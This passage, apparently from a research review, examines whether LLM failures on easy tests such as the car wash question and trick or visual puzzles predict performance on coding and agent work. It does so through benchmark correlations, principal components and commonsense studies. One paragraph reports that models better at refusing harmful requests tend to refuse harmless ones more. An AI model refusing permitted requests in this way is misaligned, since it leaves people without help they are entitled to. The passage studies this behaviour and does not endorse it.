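A deployed product can also do better or worse than its underlying model does on a bare question. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) repeated Jo's test with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instruction to set out the situation and task produced the right answer in all 100 trials when used alone, but in only 0% to 30% of trials inside the kind of long prompt that a commercial product uses. Horrocks (2026), in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, found a case where the product may have helped. GPT-5.2 with extended thinking switched off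 failed in OpenAI's own chat product but passed in Microsoft Copilot. Horrocks confirmed the failure with a retest on a new account, but he used a longer prompt for Copilot, which may explain some of the difference. A buyer would learn more from testing the complete product than from a published score for the model inside it.

An agent could ask about anything unclear, but Chris Hay, a scientist quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge*, thinks constant questions would quickly become annoying. Questions are most worthwhile before an action that is hard to reverse, such as sending a payment.

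### Deep weakness or optical illusion?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of current AI, sees a common weakness behind such failures. In *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, he treats a study by Apple as a heavy blow to the idea that language models can reason reliably. In a 2025 interview with Hoffmann for *Communications of the ACM*, he described neural networks, as people usually use them, as function approximators, which fit a curve to their training examples. They can be accurate close to those examples and badly wrong further away. If he is right, a model that fails on an altered puzzle may also fail on any kind of unusual work.

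The Apple study is weak support for Marcus's account, because some of its river-crossing puzzles had no solution. It is also hard to tell which tasks are far from the training examples. Models have helped to solve long-standing mathematical problems, which must have been unfamiliar in at least some respects, yet they still tell people to walk to a car wash. Unless we can measure distance from the training data in advance, the account can explain a failure afterwards but is little help in predicting which jobs will go wrong.

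Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, focuses more on how researchers test models. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), she describes a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions accurately, partly because malignant lesions were more often photographed beside a ruler. She argues that AI researchers should adopt the careful control experiments that psychologists use with babies and animals. Li and colleagues' pairs are controls of this kind, and they revealed correct answers that may have come from a tendency to answer cautiously.

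Mitchell and the University of Sydney both doubt that skills correlate in AI as they do in people. If they are right, a high score on school maths is weak evidence of how well a model does accounting, and so is a silly mistake in school maths, unless the cause of the mistake also affects its accounting.

Those who see the failures as artefacts stress how easily they appear and disappear. Hay says that the models failing the car wash question are mostly small ones or ones with extended thinking switched off. His colleague Marina Danilevsky says that the viral examples no longer work because models have learned them, and that people can be tricked into wrong answers too. But learning one famous example doesn't necessarily remove the underlying weakness. When Li and colleagues tested models months after the car wash question spread, most still had trouble with the tyres.

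A more careful version of the artefact argument compares these failures to optical illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even after the viewer has measured them. This doesn't mean that people can't judge lengths well enough to hang a picture. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) draws on a distinction from cognitive science between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does on a particular occasion. He asks when a machine's strange mistakes reveal a deep difference from people and when they are superficial.

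By that standard, many car wash failures look like failures of performance. Wu and colleagues could usually draw out the missing knowledge, and Jo got the right answer by changing the order in which the model wrote things down. Critics may also expect too much of people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. On the car wash question, 28.5% of people did not choose to drive.

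For someone who relies on the output, though, a contract summary with the wrong notice rule is just as wrong if the model could have read the clause correctly under a different prompt. The distinction matters in practice because a failure of performance may be easy to fix.

Illusions can also cause harm. *The Illusion-Illusion* points out that they result from specific processing and expectations, so they can recur wherever the same conditions do. A pilot approaching a lit runway over dark ground at night can feel too high and descend too early. Because these conditions are well known, aviation deals with the illusion through instruments and training. We can infer almost nothing from the illusion about the pilot's ability to read a map. Similarly, whether a model's failure matters for a job depends on whether the job recreates the conditions of the failure and whether anything in place would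 catch the mistake.

The ratings in the table are inferences from the mechanisms, since none of these studies measured errors in deployed work.

| Cause | Work where it is likely to matter | Work where it is unlikely to matter | Likely reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of a familiar template | Contracts, code or forms that look standard but contain an unusual term | Standard documents, and code with tests that cover the unusual part | Moderate; hard to notice because the output looks normal |
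| Text split into tokens | Serial numbers, character limits, spelling puzzles | Summaries and most other writing, or any job where the model can count with code | Narrow; easy to anticipate |
| Weak extraction of detail from images | Gauges, unlabelled charts, scanned forms, screenshots | The same information supplied as text or a spreadsheet | Wide in visual work, absent elsewhere |
| Unstated assumptions | Short requests whose purpose rules out the obvious action | Detailed instructions, or jobs where someone checks the plan before the agent acts | Potentially the widest, but it varies with the prompt and product |

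## Do models that do well on easy tests also do well on coding and agent tests?

If the weaknesses behind easy failures also affect real work, models that fail more easy questions should do worse on realistic tasks. Researchers don't have deployment error rates for enough models to check this, but many models have scores on both easy tests and benchmarks of coding and agent work. The same models generally lead on both. However, much of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, and it seems weaker for visual tests than for trick questions.

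### How closely the rankings agree

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, compared how models ranked on 15 benchmarks, where every pair of benchmarks had at least five models in common. It sorted the benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other. The median Spearman correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73 overall, 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. A model's rank on a maths test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as its rank on another coding test does.

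With only five models, a high correlation can arise by chance. The median correlation is more reliable than any single one because it draws on all 105 pairs of the 15 benchmarks, but many pairs share the same models, so they aren't 105 independent pieces of evidence.

Other collections of benchmarks give broadly similar results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two earlier studies that found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed results from July 2026 on 12 benchmarks, four of which test professional or agent work. One of the four is Terminal-Bench, in which an agent completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. The average correlation was 0.79 across 96 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The professional and agent tests correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as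 with one another. None of the 12 benchmarks consists of trick questions, altered puzzles or perceptual probes, so Zhu's figures show only that agent tests and ordinary academic tests rank models similarly.

### Old models and new models

Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that its correlations depend on how far apart the models' release dates are. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019. The time-horizon benchmark from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking has more room to differ from those of other tests. According to Epoch, wide gaps between release dates help explain some of the high correlations for METR's benchmark and for FrontierMath,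 a test of very hard mathematics, although current models do differ on both.

The invented scores below show how strong this effect can be.

| Model | Release year | Easy-test score | Easy-test rank | Agent-test score | Agent-test rank | Squared difference between the two ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 62% | 5 | 18% | 7 | 4 |
| B | 2024 | 58% | 6 | 27% | 5 | 1 |
| C | 2024 | 55% | 7 | 14% | 8 | 1 |
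| D | 2024 | 51% | 8 | 22% | 6 | 4 |
| E | 2026 | 96% | 1 | 70% | 2 | 1 |
| F | 2026 | 94% | 2 | 61% | 4 | 4 |
| G | 2026 | 91% | 3 | 74% | 1 | 4 |
| H | 2026 | 89% | 4 | 66% | 3 | 1 |

For all eight models, the squared differences add up to 20 and rho is 1 − (6 × 20)/(8 × 63), or 0.76, slightly higher than Epoch's median. But among the four models from each year taken separately, the squared differences add up to 10 and rho is 1 − (6 × 10)/(4 × 15), or 0. The easy test separates the 2026 models from the 2024 models, which the release dates already do, but it does not help in choosing between E, F, G and H.

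Real scores are less extreme, but they are still closely tied to release date. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) placed models on a general capability scale and found a correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. It notes that almost any competent measure of capability would correlate with release date.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tried to remove the effect of time. For 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, he fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The average correlation between benchmarks was still 0.71, so models that were good for their time on one test tended to be good for their time on the others.

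He also compared models released within the same period, using four benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.90 among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 0.43 among four models released from September 2024 onwards. The drop may mean developers have begun to specialise, but four models are too few to rule out chance.

### One dimension behind many tests

Principal component analysis is a standard way to look for a general capability factor in benchmark scores. For example, a chart might show each model as a dot, with its trick-question score along the bottom and its coding score up the side. If the dots lie close to a diagonal line, a model's position along the line gives a good idea of both scores.

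The analysis first finds the direction in which the dots are most spread out, called the first component. The second component is the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining spread. With 30 benchmarks, the chart would have 30 dimensions, but the procedure would be the same.

Statisticians measure the spread as variance. For two tests on a common scale with a positive correlation *r*, the first component captures (1 + *r*)/2 of the variance. A correlation of 0.73 gives about 87%, while a correlation of zero gives 50%, the same as the second component. Each component is a weighted sum of the test scores, so a test with a larger weight has more influence on a model's position along that component.

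Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this analysis to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half of the variance, and the weights Epoch lists for it are all positive and fairly similar. SimpleBench, the test of trick questions about everyday situations, had a weight of 0.27, compared with 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), 0.25 for the main part of FrontierMath, and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified (agents fixing bugs in real software).

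Models therefore rank in much the same order on trick questions as on hard science and coding tests. This supports the claim that models that fail more trick questions are weaker at other work, at least on benchmarks. But it also suggests that SimpleBench may largely be another measure of general capability, one that would improve predictions little beyond what other benchmarks already provide.

Epoch AI turns this shared dimension into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it now calculates from 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. The index had a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks in Epoch's correlation study, though the correlation with one of them was only 0.46. These correlations are partly circular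 because the benchmarks feed into the index.

Release date affects the shared dimension too. Zhu used factor analysis, a related method that covers only the variance that tests share. The main factor accounted for 74.5% of that shared variance, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. After Zhu adjusted every score for release date, the factor's share fell to 59.6%, though the true fall could be anywhere from zero to more than twice that size.

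#### The weaker second component

VPCT is a visual physics test in which a model looks at a picture of a ball and some ramps and predicts which bucket the ball will land in. It has a weight of −0.28 on Epoch's second component. OSWorld, in which agents operate a computer, has a weight of 0.35, and The Agent Company, a test of office tasks, has the largest weight, at 0.42.

The opposite signs mean that, among models with the same general capability, those that did better on OSWorld tended to do worse on VPCT. Scores on both tests can still rise with general capability, so a poor VPCT score doesn't imply that a model will be good at agent work. The result is somewhat surprising because agents on OSWorld often have to read screenshots. Finding a button and predicting the path of a ball may require different visual skills, or the component may have little to do with vision.

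This component is also only "borderline significant", according to Epoch, because it was barely larger than the components that random numbers produce. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so it may reflect Anthropic's decision to concentrate on agent work more than any general conflict between visual and agent skills. Many scores were missing, and Epoch estimated each one from the five most similar models, which probably strengthens the main pattern in the data and blurs the smaller ones.

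Epoch considers two explanations for the dominant first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers improve all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores, although Epoch takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent one.

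The reason for the correlation affects how useful easy tests are as a warning. If the correlation is contingent, a developer could train a model on trick questions and raise its SimpleBench score without making it any better at software repair. The correlation would then weaken, even though it held for earlier models.

### Four abilities instead of one

A single ability scale fits poorly when it includes people as well as models. Three volunteers answered nearly every VPCT question correctly, but highly skilled people without training in the relevant science scored about 22% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would give 25%. Many models do worse than the volunteers on VPCT but better than the non-experts on GPQA Diamond. On a single scale, whoever has more ability should do better on both tests, so people would have to rank both above and below those models.

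In September 2026, researchers extended Epoch's index to four abilities. They gave each model, and each of nine groups of people, a separate value for every ability. Each benchmark has a difficulty *d* and four weights, *w*₁ to *w*₄, which set how much each ability counts. For a model with abilities *a*₁ to *a*₄, the expected score is:

*g* + (1 − *g*) × *S*(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *w*₃*a*₃ + *w*₄*a*₄ − *d*)

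Here *g* is the score from guessing, and *S* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The weights are all positive, so more of any ability never lowers the expected score, and strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

VPCT and ARC-AGI define one axis. In ARC-AGI's puzzles, the test-taker works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects, and SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, help define another axis. The other two axes cover scientific knowledge and older question-answering tests. ARC-AGI is only loosely human-easy, because average people score about 77% on the first version and 60% on the second.

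This appears to separate easy tests from real work, but the evidence is limited because only 6% of the possible scores were available, or about six for each model or group of people. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced two different sets of axes. The researchers got a single set only after assuming that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last.

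Even then, four of the ten runs reached a second solution that fitted the scores equally well. It had the same four axes but placed the groups of people and 18 older or smaller models differently on the agent axis.

The evidence for more than one ability is stronger than the evidence for these particular four. The four-ability version predicted held-out scores far better than a single scale did, and most of that improvement was present before the researchers added their assumptions. Some of the improvement probably comes from including people, whose strengths differ greatly from those of models, so it may overstate how much the models differ from one another.

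#### Separate axes can still be correlated

Reading and arithmetic are separate abilities, but children who are good at one tend to be good at the other. Similarly, a model's visual puzzle ability could be separate from its agent ability and still help predict it. Principal component analysis can't show this relationship because it forces the components to be uncorrelated, whereas the four-ability model allows abilities to be correlated.

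When Zhu divided the date-adjusted scores into three factors, the professional and agent tests grouped together on one of them, but that factor correlated at 0.67 with another. A different pair of factors correlated at 0.72. Zhu treats the three factors as exploratory because the statistical rule chosen in advance supported only one factor.

Epoch's median correlations allow a similar rough estimate. It assumes that each category of benchmark measures one ability and that all the benchmarks measure their abilities equally well. Dividing the correlation between categories by the correlation within them then gives 0.68/0.79, or about 0.86, as the correlation between the abilities themselves. The abilities would be distinguishable, but a model strong in one would usually be strong in the others. Part of that 0.86 would again come from release dates.

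### Puzzle scores and users' preferences

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compares ARC-AGI scores with rankings from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Models with higher ARC-AGI scores did not necessarily rank higher with users. Dhar and colleagues conclude that puzzles like ARC-AGI's are a poor guide to practical usefulness, but they chart the mismatch without giving a correlation coefficient, so its size is hard to judge.

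A broader measure is a better predictor than ARC-AGI. *The Price of Intelligence* found a correlation of 0.70 between its general capability scale and users' preferences across 69 models. A scale built from many benchmarks averages out the peculiarities of each, while ARC-AGI tests one unusual kind of puzzle.

Neither result provides much evidence about reliability. LMArena voters may prefer a clear, friendly answer without noticing a mistake in it, and they usually can't see whether the model would give the same answer again.

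### Why the correlation can disappear

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) found little sign that general tests predict how well models do on agent tasks. It compared 12 models' published results on tests of knowledge, mathematics and short coding problems with their results on software repair, command-line work and customer service. The correlations were weak and mostly negative. Six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, differed by as much as 30 points on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but did about as well at software repair as two models that scored above 92.

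One reason is that the models had such similar scores on the general tests. If two tests have a correlation *r* across a wide range of models, the correlation in a narrower group is roughly:

*ru*/√(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Here *u* is the spread of scores on the first test in the narrow group, as a fraction of the spread in the wide one. If *r* is 0.8 and *u* is 0.25, the correlation in the narrow group falls to 0.2/√0.4, or about 0.32. A sample of 12 models from such a group would show a negative correlation about one time in six by chance. Because Qin and colleagues used the same models for every comparison, several correlations could turn negative together.

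The study's design also made a strong correlation less likely. The general scores came from base models, which have learned from large amounts of text but have not yet had the further training that teaches them to follow instructions, while the agent scores came from the finished versions. Developers differ in how much of that further training they devote to agent work, so it could change how the models rank.

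Qin and colleagues then wrote multiple-choice and text-completion questions based on the steps of successful agent runs, such as choosing the next step in a plan to fix a bug. Base models' scores on these questions correlated strongly and positively with the finished models' results on SWE-bench Verified. The weak results for the general tests therefore can't be due only to the difference between base and finished models, and the content of the questions seems to matter too. None of the general tests consisted of trick questions or perceptual probes, so the study doesn't show how well those would have predicted results on SWE-bench Verified.

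### When a test's label means little

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) appear to have reached the opposite result in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. They labelled each benchmark by what its makers said it measured, such as reasoning or knowledge. If the labels described distinct abilities, two reasoning tests should have ranked models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test did.

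Leaving aside summarisation, which did stand apart, the average correlation between two capability tests was practically the same whether or not they shared a label. This held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. A label such as "common sense" or "reasoning" is therefore little help in predicting how a test will rank models.

How a test was graded mattered more than its label. Benchmarks graded by a language model tended to rank models similarly, even when their labels differed. Format might also explain part of the difference between easy tests and agent tests. SimpleBench is multiple choice, while an agent on OSWorld must carry out a long series of actions.

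Desai and colleagues tested only tasks with a single request and reply, so their study can't show whether agent work is a separate ability. They also did not control for general capability, which may have hidden real differences between the labels.

Unlike capability tests, safety tests with the same label often correlated only weakly with one another. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless ones, with an average correlation of −0.42 between the two scores. A general capability score therefore can't replace a measure of a model's safety, even if it predicts coding results well.

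### How the results fit together

The studies disagree mostly because they compared different sets of models. The open models in Desai and colleagues' study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Epoch's benchmarks cover models released over several years. When models differ this much in capability, almost any test will put the strongest near the top and the weakest near the bottom, whatever it is meant to measure. Qin and colleagues compared models that already had similar scores on general tests, so each developer's priorities had more influence on the ranking.

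A buyer choosing between the current leading models is in much the same position as Qin and colleagues. A two-point difference on an easy test is probably weak evidence of which model will be better at a long coding task. A 30-point difference is more informative, but other benchmarks usually already distinguish models that far apart.

Among the easy tests, SimpleBench follows the general pattern closely, so trick questions seem to be a reasonable guide to a model's overall standing. VPCT and ARC-AGI follow it less closely. This might reflect a separate visual or abstract ability, but the evidence for one comes from a single borderline component and a single sparse dataset.

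The *ADELE technical blog* objects that models with only one to three underlying capabilities could not have a jagged mix of strengths and weaknesses, and that these analyses use too narrow a range of benchmarks. The point about range is fair, since a skill that no benchmark tests can't appear as a component. But a single dimension is compatible with jaggedness if all the models share the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

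Suppose three models score 90%, 94% and 98% on questions about text, and 60%, 70% and 80% on similar questions about images. The two rankings are identical, so the correlation is perfect and one number is enough to order the models. A company could use that number to pick the best model and still find that it gets one in five image questions wrong.

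## Do easy tests add anything beyond general capability?

For a buyer who already has a model's general capability score, an easy test is useful only if it improves the prediction of real-world reliability. Few studies have checked whether it does. The closest one used commonsense tests and found no clear improvement after allowing for other differences between models, but it covered too few models to rule out a modest improvement.

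### What is left after general capability

The partial correlation between an easy test and an agent test, controlling for general capability, is high if models that do better on the easy test than their general capability predicts also tend to do better than predicted on the agent test. To calculate it, a researcher fits one straight line that predicts easy-test scores from general capability and another that predicts agent-test scores from general capability. She then correlates how far each model falls above or below the first line with how far it falls above or below the second.

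She can calculate it directly from three ordinary correlations:

partial correlation = (*a* − *bc*) / √[(1 − *b*²)(1 − *c*²)]

Here *a* is the correlation between the two tests, *b* is the correlation between the easy test and general capability, and *c* is the correlation between the agent test and general capability.

Suppose an easy test and an agent test correlate at 0.7 with each other and at 0.8 each with general capability. If general capability were the only link between the tests, they would correlate at 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8), so it accounts for most of the 0.7. The partial correlation, which controls for general capability, is (0.7 − 0.64)/0.36, or about 0.17. General capability alone accounts for 64% of the variance in agent-test scores, and adding the easy test raises this to 65%.

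An effect this small is hard to detect. A researcher would need about 280 models to have an 80% chance of finding a true partial correlation of 0.17 at the usual 5% significance level.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, because they can measure general capability only imperfectly. Suppose that each of the two tests correlates at 0.8 with general capability and that nothing else links them, so they correlate at 0.64 with each other. If a researcher's measure of general capability correlates at 0.9 with general capability itself, each test correlates at 0.72 with her measure (0.8 × 0.9). The partial correlation between the tests, controlling for her measure, is then 0.25 instead of zero. The easy test is only helping to measure general capability more accurately, but she could conclude that it adds something of its own.

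### Commonsense tests and 23 models

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 open-weight models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, drawn from six families. Four of the families (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral) date from 2024, and the other two (OPT and Pythia) from 2022 and 2023.

Each model was tested on four commonsense benchmarks. WinoGrande has sentences with a blank and two possible words to fill it, and the right choice depends on everyday knowledge. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a situation. Social IQA covers people's motives and reactions, and Physical IQA covers the use of objects. Like the car wash question, these questions depend on something the text leaves unsaid, though they are not trick questions. WinoGrande is also easy for people, who get about 94% of it right.

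Gevers and Daelemans also tested the models on a reworked version of each benchmark and on three control tests: grammar questions from BLiMP, maths and logic questions from MMLU-Redux, and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. They then compared the scores with results on eight other tasks, which they call downstream tasks. They scored these tasks by accuracy and by macro-F1, which gives each answer category equal weight so that a model can't do well by always choosing the most common answer.

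| Downstream task | What the model has to work out | Questions | Correlation with commonsense tests | Prediction for unseen model families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What a character believes, even if it is wrong | about 192 | Strong | Good |
| TRIP | Whether a series of physical events is plausible | about 100 | Strong | Good |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | about 201 | No reliable positive link | Modest |
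| SARC7 | What kind of sarcasm a remark contains | about 100 | Positive, mainly for accuracy | Poor |
| Implicature | What a sentence suggests without stating it | about 121 | Negative for macro-F1 | Positive for macro-F1 only |
| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is really a request | about 64 | Some negative links | Positive for macro-F1 only |
| TimeDial | Which time expression fits a conversation | 60 | No reliable positive link | Positive for accuracy only |
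| CEI | What a speaker feels | 31 | No reliable positive link | Poor |

The commonsense tests therefore predicted accuracy well on False Beliefs and TRIP but unreliably on the other tasks. Averaged over the eight tasks, each test's correlation with accuracy was only 0.25 to 0.38. A model's rank on a commonsense test typically differed from its rank on a downstream task by about six places. With 23 models, the average difference would be 7.7 places if the two rankings were unrelated.

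Across the whole study, pairs of tests on the same subject correlated less strongly than pairs on different subjects. If Social IQA measured a distinct social ability, for example, it should have predicted the social tasks especially well. The weaker correlation within subjects is evidence against the idea that a model's weakness on one kind of easy question predicts the same kind of error elsewhere, at least when comparing models with one another.

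#### After the controls

Scores on some control tests also predicted scores on the downstream tasks. MMLU-Redux scores, for example, predicted False Beliefs scores, although maths and logic questions have little to do with a character's mistaken beliefs. Gevers and Daelemans therefore calculated partial correlations that controlled for model size, model family and scores on the control tests.

The researchers also had to correct for the number of comparisons. Testing 100 unrelated pairs at the 5% level will produce about five that look significant by chance, so the correction requires stronger evidence for each pair. No partial correlation remained significant after the correction, though some estimates were still large, especially the one between HellaSwag and TRIP.

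A study of this size could easily miss a real effect. It has only 23 models and nine control variables: five yes-or-no variables for the six families, one for model size, and three for the control tests. With that many controls, a partial correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant, even before the correction. An easy test could add a useful amount beyond general capability with a partial correlation well below that.

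### How both results can be true

In a more practical test, Gevers and Daelemans also fitted a regression, a formula that predicts one number from others, on five of the six families and used it to predict the sixth family's downstream scores. They repeated this until each family had been left out once. The basic formula used model size and the average control-test score, and the extended formulas added commonsense scores.

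They measured success with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. Adding commonsense scores raised *R*² for accuracy on TRIP from about 0.04 to 0.45, and on False Beliefs from about −0.28 to 0.48. *R*² for Presupposition reached 0.24. For CEI and SARC7, every formula predicted accuracy less well than always guessing the average.

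These gains and the partial correlations seem to conflict because the two calculations use different information. Suppose every Qwen model beats every OPT model of the same size on both HellaSwag and TRIP. The partial correlation doesn't reflect this, because controlling for family removes any difference between the families' averages. It uses only differences within families, such as whether the Qwen models that are unusually good at HellaSwag for their size are also unusually good at TRIP. Each family has only two to five models, so there is little data for this comparison.

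The prediction test can't control for family, because the average for a family that wasn't used to fit the formula is unknown. A HellaSwag score then helps by showing whether the new family is more like Qwen or OPT. Part of what the score picks up may be the difference between generations, since the OPT and Pythia models were older and, unlike all the others, had no training in following instructions.

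The partial correlations had to pass a corrected significance test, but Gevers and Daelemans treat the prediction results as descriptive because there were only six families to predict.

A buyer considering a model from an unfamiliar developer faces much the same task as the prediction test, so the gains from adding commonsense tests could have practical value. But the baseline was weak, since size and three control tests predicted False Beliefs worse than a constant guess would have. The smaller models probably scored close to chance on GPQA Diamond, which would make the control average a poor measure of their general capability. The commonsense tests may have helped mainly by measuring that capability better.

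When models' average scores already predict a benchmark well, more detailed measures have less room to improve the prediction. Zhu withheld each of 12 benchmarks in turn and predicted the models' scores on it from the other 11. For the four benchmarks of professional and agent work, the average score on the other tests gave an *R*² of 0.77. Replacing the average with three separate factors raised this to 0.81.

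The three factors improved the prediction even though Zhu's rule for counting factors supported only one. He explains that a new factor has to stand out clearly from random data, which is difficult with a small sample, while a small but steady gain in prediction is easier to establish. The gain appeared only with linear methods and reversed with methods based on decision trees. It was also at least as large for the other eight benchmarks, so it doesn't suggest that professional work is special. None of the 12 benchmarks was an easy test, but the improvement from 0.77 to 0.81 gives a more realistic idea of what extra tests might add for a buyer who already has a good general index.

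#### From downstream tasks to deployment

The eight "downstream" tasks are text datasets, not deployed uses, and several look like human-easy tests themselves. Gevers and Daelemans suggest that False Beliefs and TRIP may have been predictable because they closely resemble the commonsense benchmarks in content and form. If so, the study's best results are the least informative about work that doesn't resemble a benchmark.

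Gevers and Daelemans counted the answer option to which each model assigned the highest probability as its choice, instead of having the models write answers. This scores all the tests the same way and removes random variation, but it also means the study measured accuracy, not reliability across repeated runs.

Some scores may have been hard to predict because the tests were short. CEI had only 31 questions, so a model that could answer half of such questions would typically score about nine percentage points too high or too low by luck. No test could predict scores that noisy very well. Presupposition and Implicature had many more questions, so noise is a weaker explanation for the failure to predict their scores.

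The models are also much less capable than today's best models. Commonsense tests might add less for today's models, because their scores on these tests are probably all close to the maximum, but the tests might add more if general benchmarks no longer distinguish those models well.

### A cleaner test that predicted less

Gevers and Daelemans included the reworked benchmarks to test whether improving a benchmark's questions makes it a better predictor. For three of the four pairs, the new version ranked the models much as the original had, and the two did not differ reliably in how well they predicted the downstream tasks. The exception was WinoGrande, which correlated at 0.88 with False Beliefs, while its paraphrased version, WinoWhat, correlated at only 0.35.

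Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) paraphrased WinoGrande in *WinoWhat* to address a possible weakness in how it is usually scored. The usual method puts each option in the blank and compares the probabilities a model assigns to the rest of the sentence, so a model might choose an option because the ending reads more naturally after it. They used language models to rewrite each sentence with the blank at the end, so that the score would depend only on the option itself. They then checked the results by hand, corrected 433 sentences and removed 82 whose originals were faulty.

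Every model tested did worse on the paraphrases. The largest Llama 2 model fell from 78% to 70%, where guessing would give 50%. Memorised sentences don't explain the drop, because the Pythia models also scored lower, and their training data contained none of the WinoGrande sentences that the researchers checked.

Lower scores may have made WinoWhat a worse predictor. The four Pythia models scored between 54% and 63% on the original sentences but only 52% or 53% on the paraphrases, so their order on WinoWhat is mostly luck. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Gevers and Daelemans tested nine Pythia and OPT models, and randomly shuffling the nine lowest of 23 models would reduce a perfect rank correlation only to about 0.94. The paraphrases must also have changed the order of stronger models or mixed them with weaker ones.

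Another possibility is that the same shortcuts work on both the original WinoGrande and False Beliefs. The paraphrases would then have weakened the prediction by removing those shortcuts. A correlation that depends on shortcuts would be of little use to an employer unless they also worked on the job.

The drop from 0.88 to 0.35 is also the clearest difference among 32 comparisons (four pairs of tests and eight tasks), so chance may have exaggerated it. Averaged over all eight tasks, the correlations with accuracy were 0.34 for WinoGrande and 0.25 for WinoWhat. Even so, a cleaner test is not automatically a better predictor, and neither is an altered puzzle. Changing a famous puzzle can reveal that a model is reciting the old solution, but we would have to compare scores on the new puzzle with results at work to learn whether it predicts them any better.

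### Short tests that kept some predictive power

Some short tests seem to add information beyond a general capability score. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, gave 55 models several word tests that psychologists use to study creativity. In the Remote Associates Test, the test-taker finds a word that goes with three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "swiss" and "cake". In the Divergent Association Task, the test-taker names ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible.

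The Remote Associates Test and the Divergent Association Task both correlated with three benchmarks of creative writing. The researchers then removed the part of each writing score that they could predict from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. The Remote Associates Test's correlations fell from between 0.44 and 0.62 to between 0.08 and 0.28, and none remained statistically significant. The Divergent Association Task kept correlations of 0.39, 0.53 and 0.68.

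MMLU-Pro is only one measure of general capability, so some of what remained might still be general capability that it missed. The surviving test also did not predict how varied a model's answers would be when users asked the same open-ended question repeatedly, even though it is supposed to measure divergent thinking. GPT-5.4 had the highest score on the test but included the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists.

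Schapiro and colleagues also worked out how much a test can add. Let *v* be the correlation between the test and the outcome, and *R* the correlation between the outcome and its prediction from general capability. The test's correlation with the part of the outcome that general capability doesn't explain can be at most:

*v*√(1 − *R*²) + |*R*|√(1 − *v*²)

For users' votes on creative writing, *R* is 0.87. A test that matched the votes perfectly (*v* = 1) would correlate at only 0.49 with the part of the votes that MMLU-Pro doesn't explain, because most of its score would repeat what MMLU-Pro measures. But a test with a *v* of 0.49 could match the unexplained part perfectly.

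The test that adds the most to a general index may therefore be a mediocre predictor on its own. A buyer who chooses the easy test with the highest raw correlation may just be choosing another measure of general capability. By this reasoning, a visual test such as VPCT, which correlates only loosely with the general ranking, has more room to add information than SimpleBench does. Whether it does depends on the job, since a test can also differ from the general ranking in ways unrelated to the work.

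### An older case: image classifiers

Before large language models were widely used, researchers faced a similar problem with image classifiers, programs that sort photographs into categories. They wanted to know which classifiers would work well on unfamiliar photographs, and distorting existing pictures was much easier than collecting new ones.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) compared 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions. The classifiers all identified the kinds of objects found in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some conditions changed the images artificially, such as by adding blur, simulated fog, or tiny alterations calculated to fool a classifier. Others tested natural changes, such as those in ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by closely following the original procedure.

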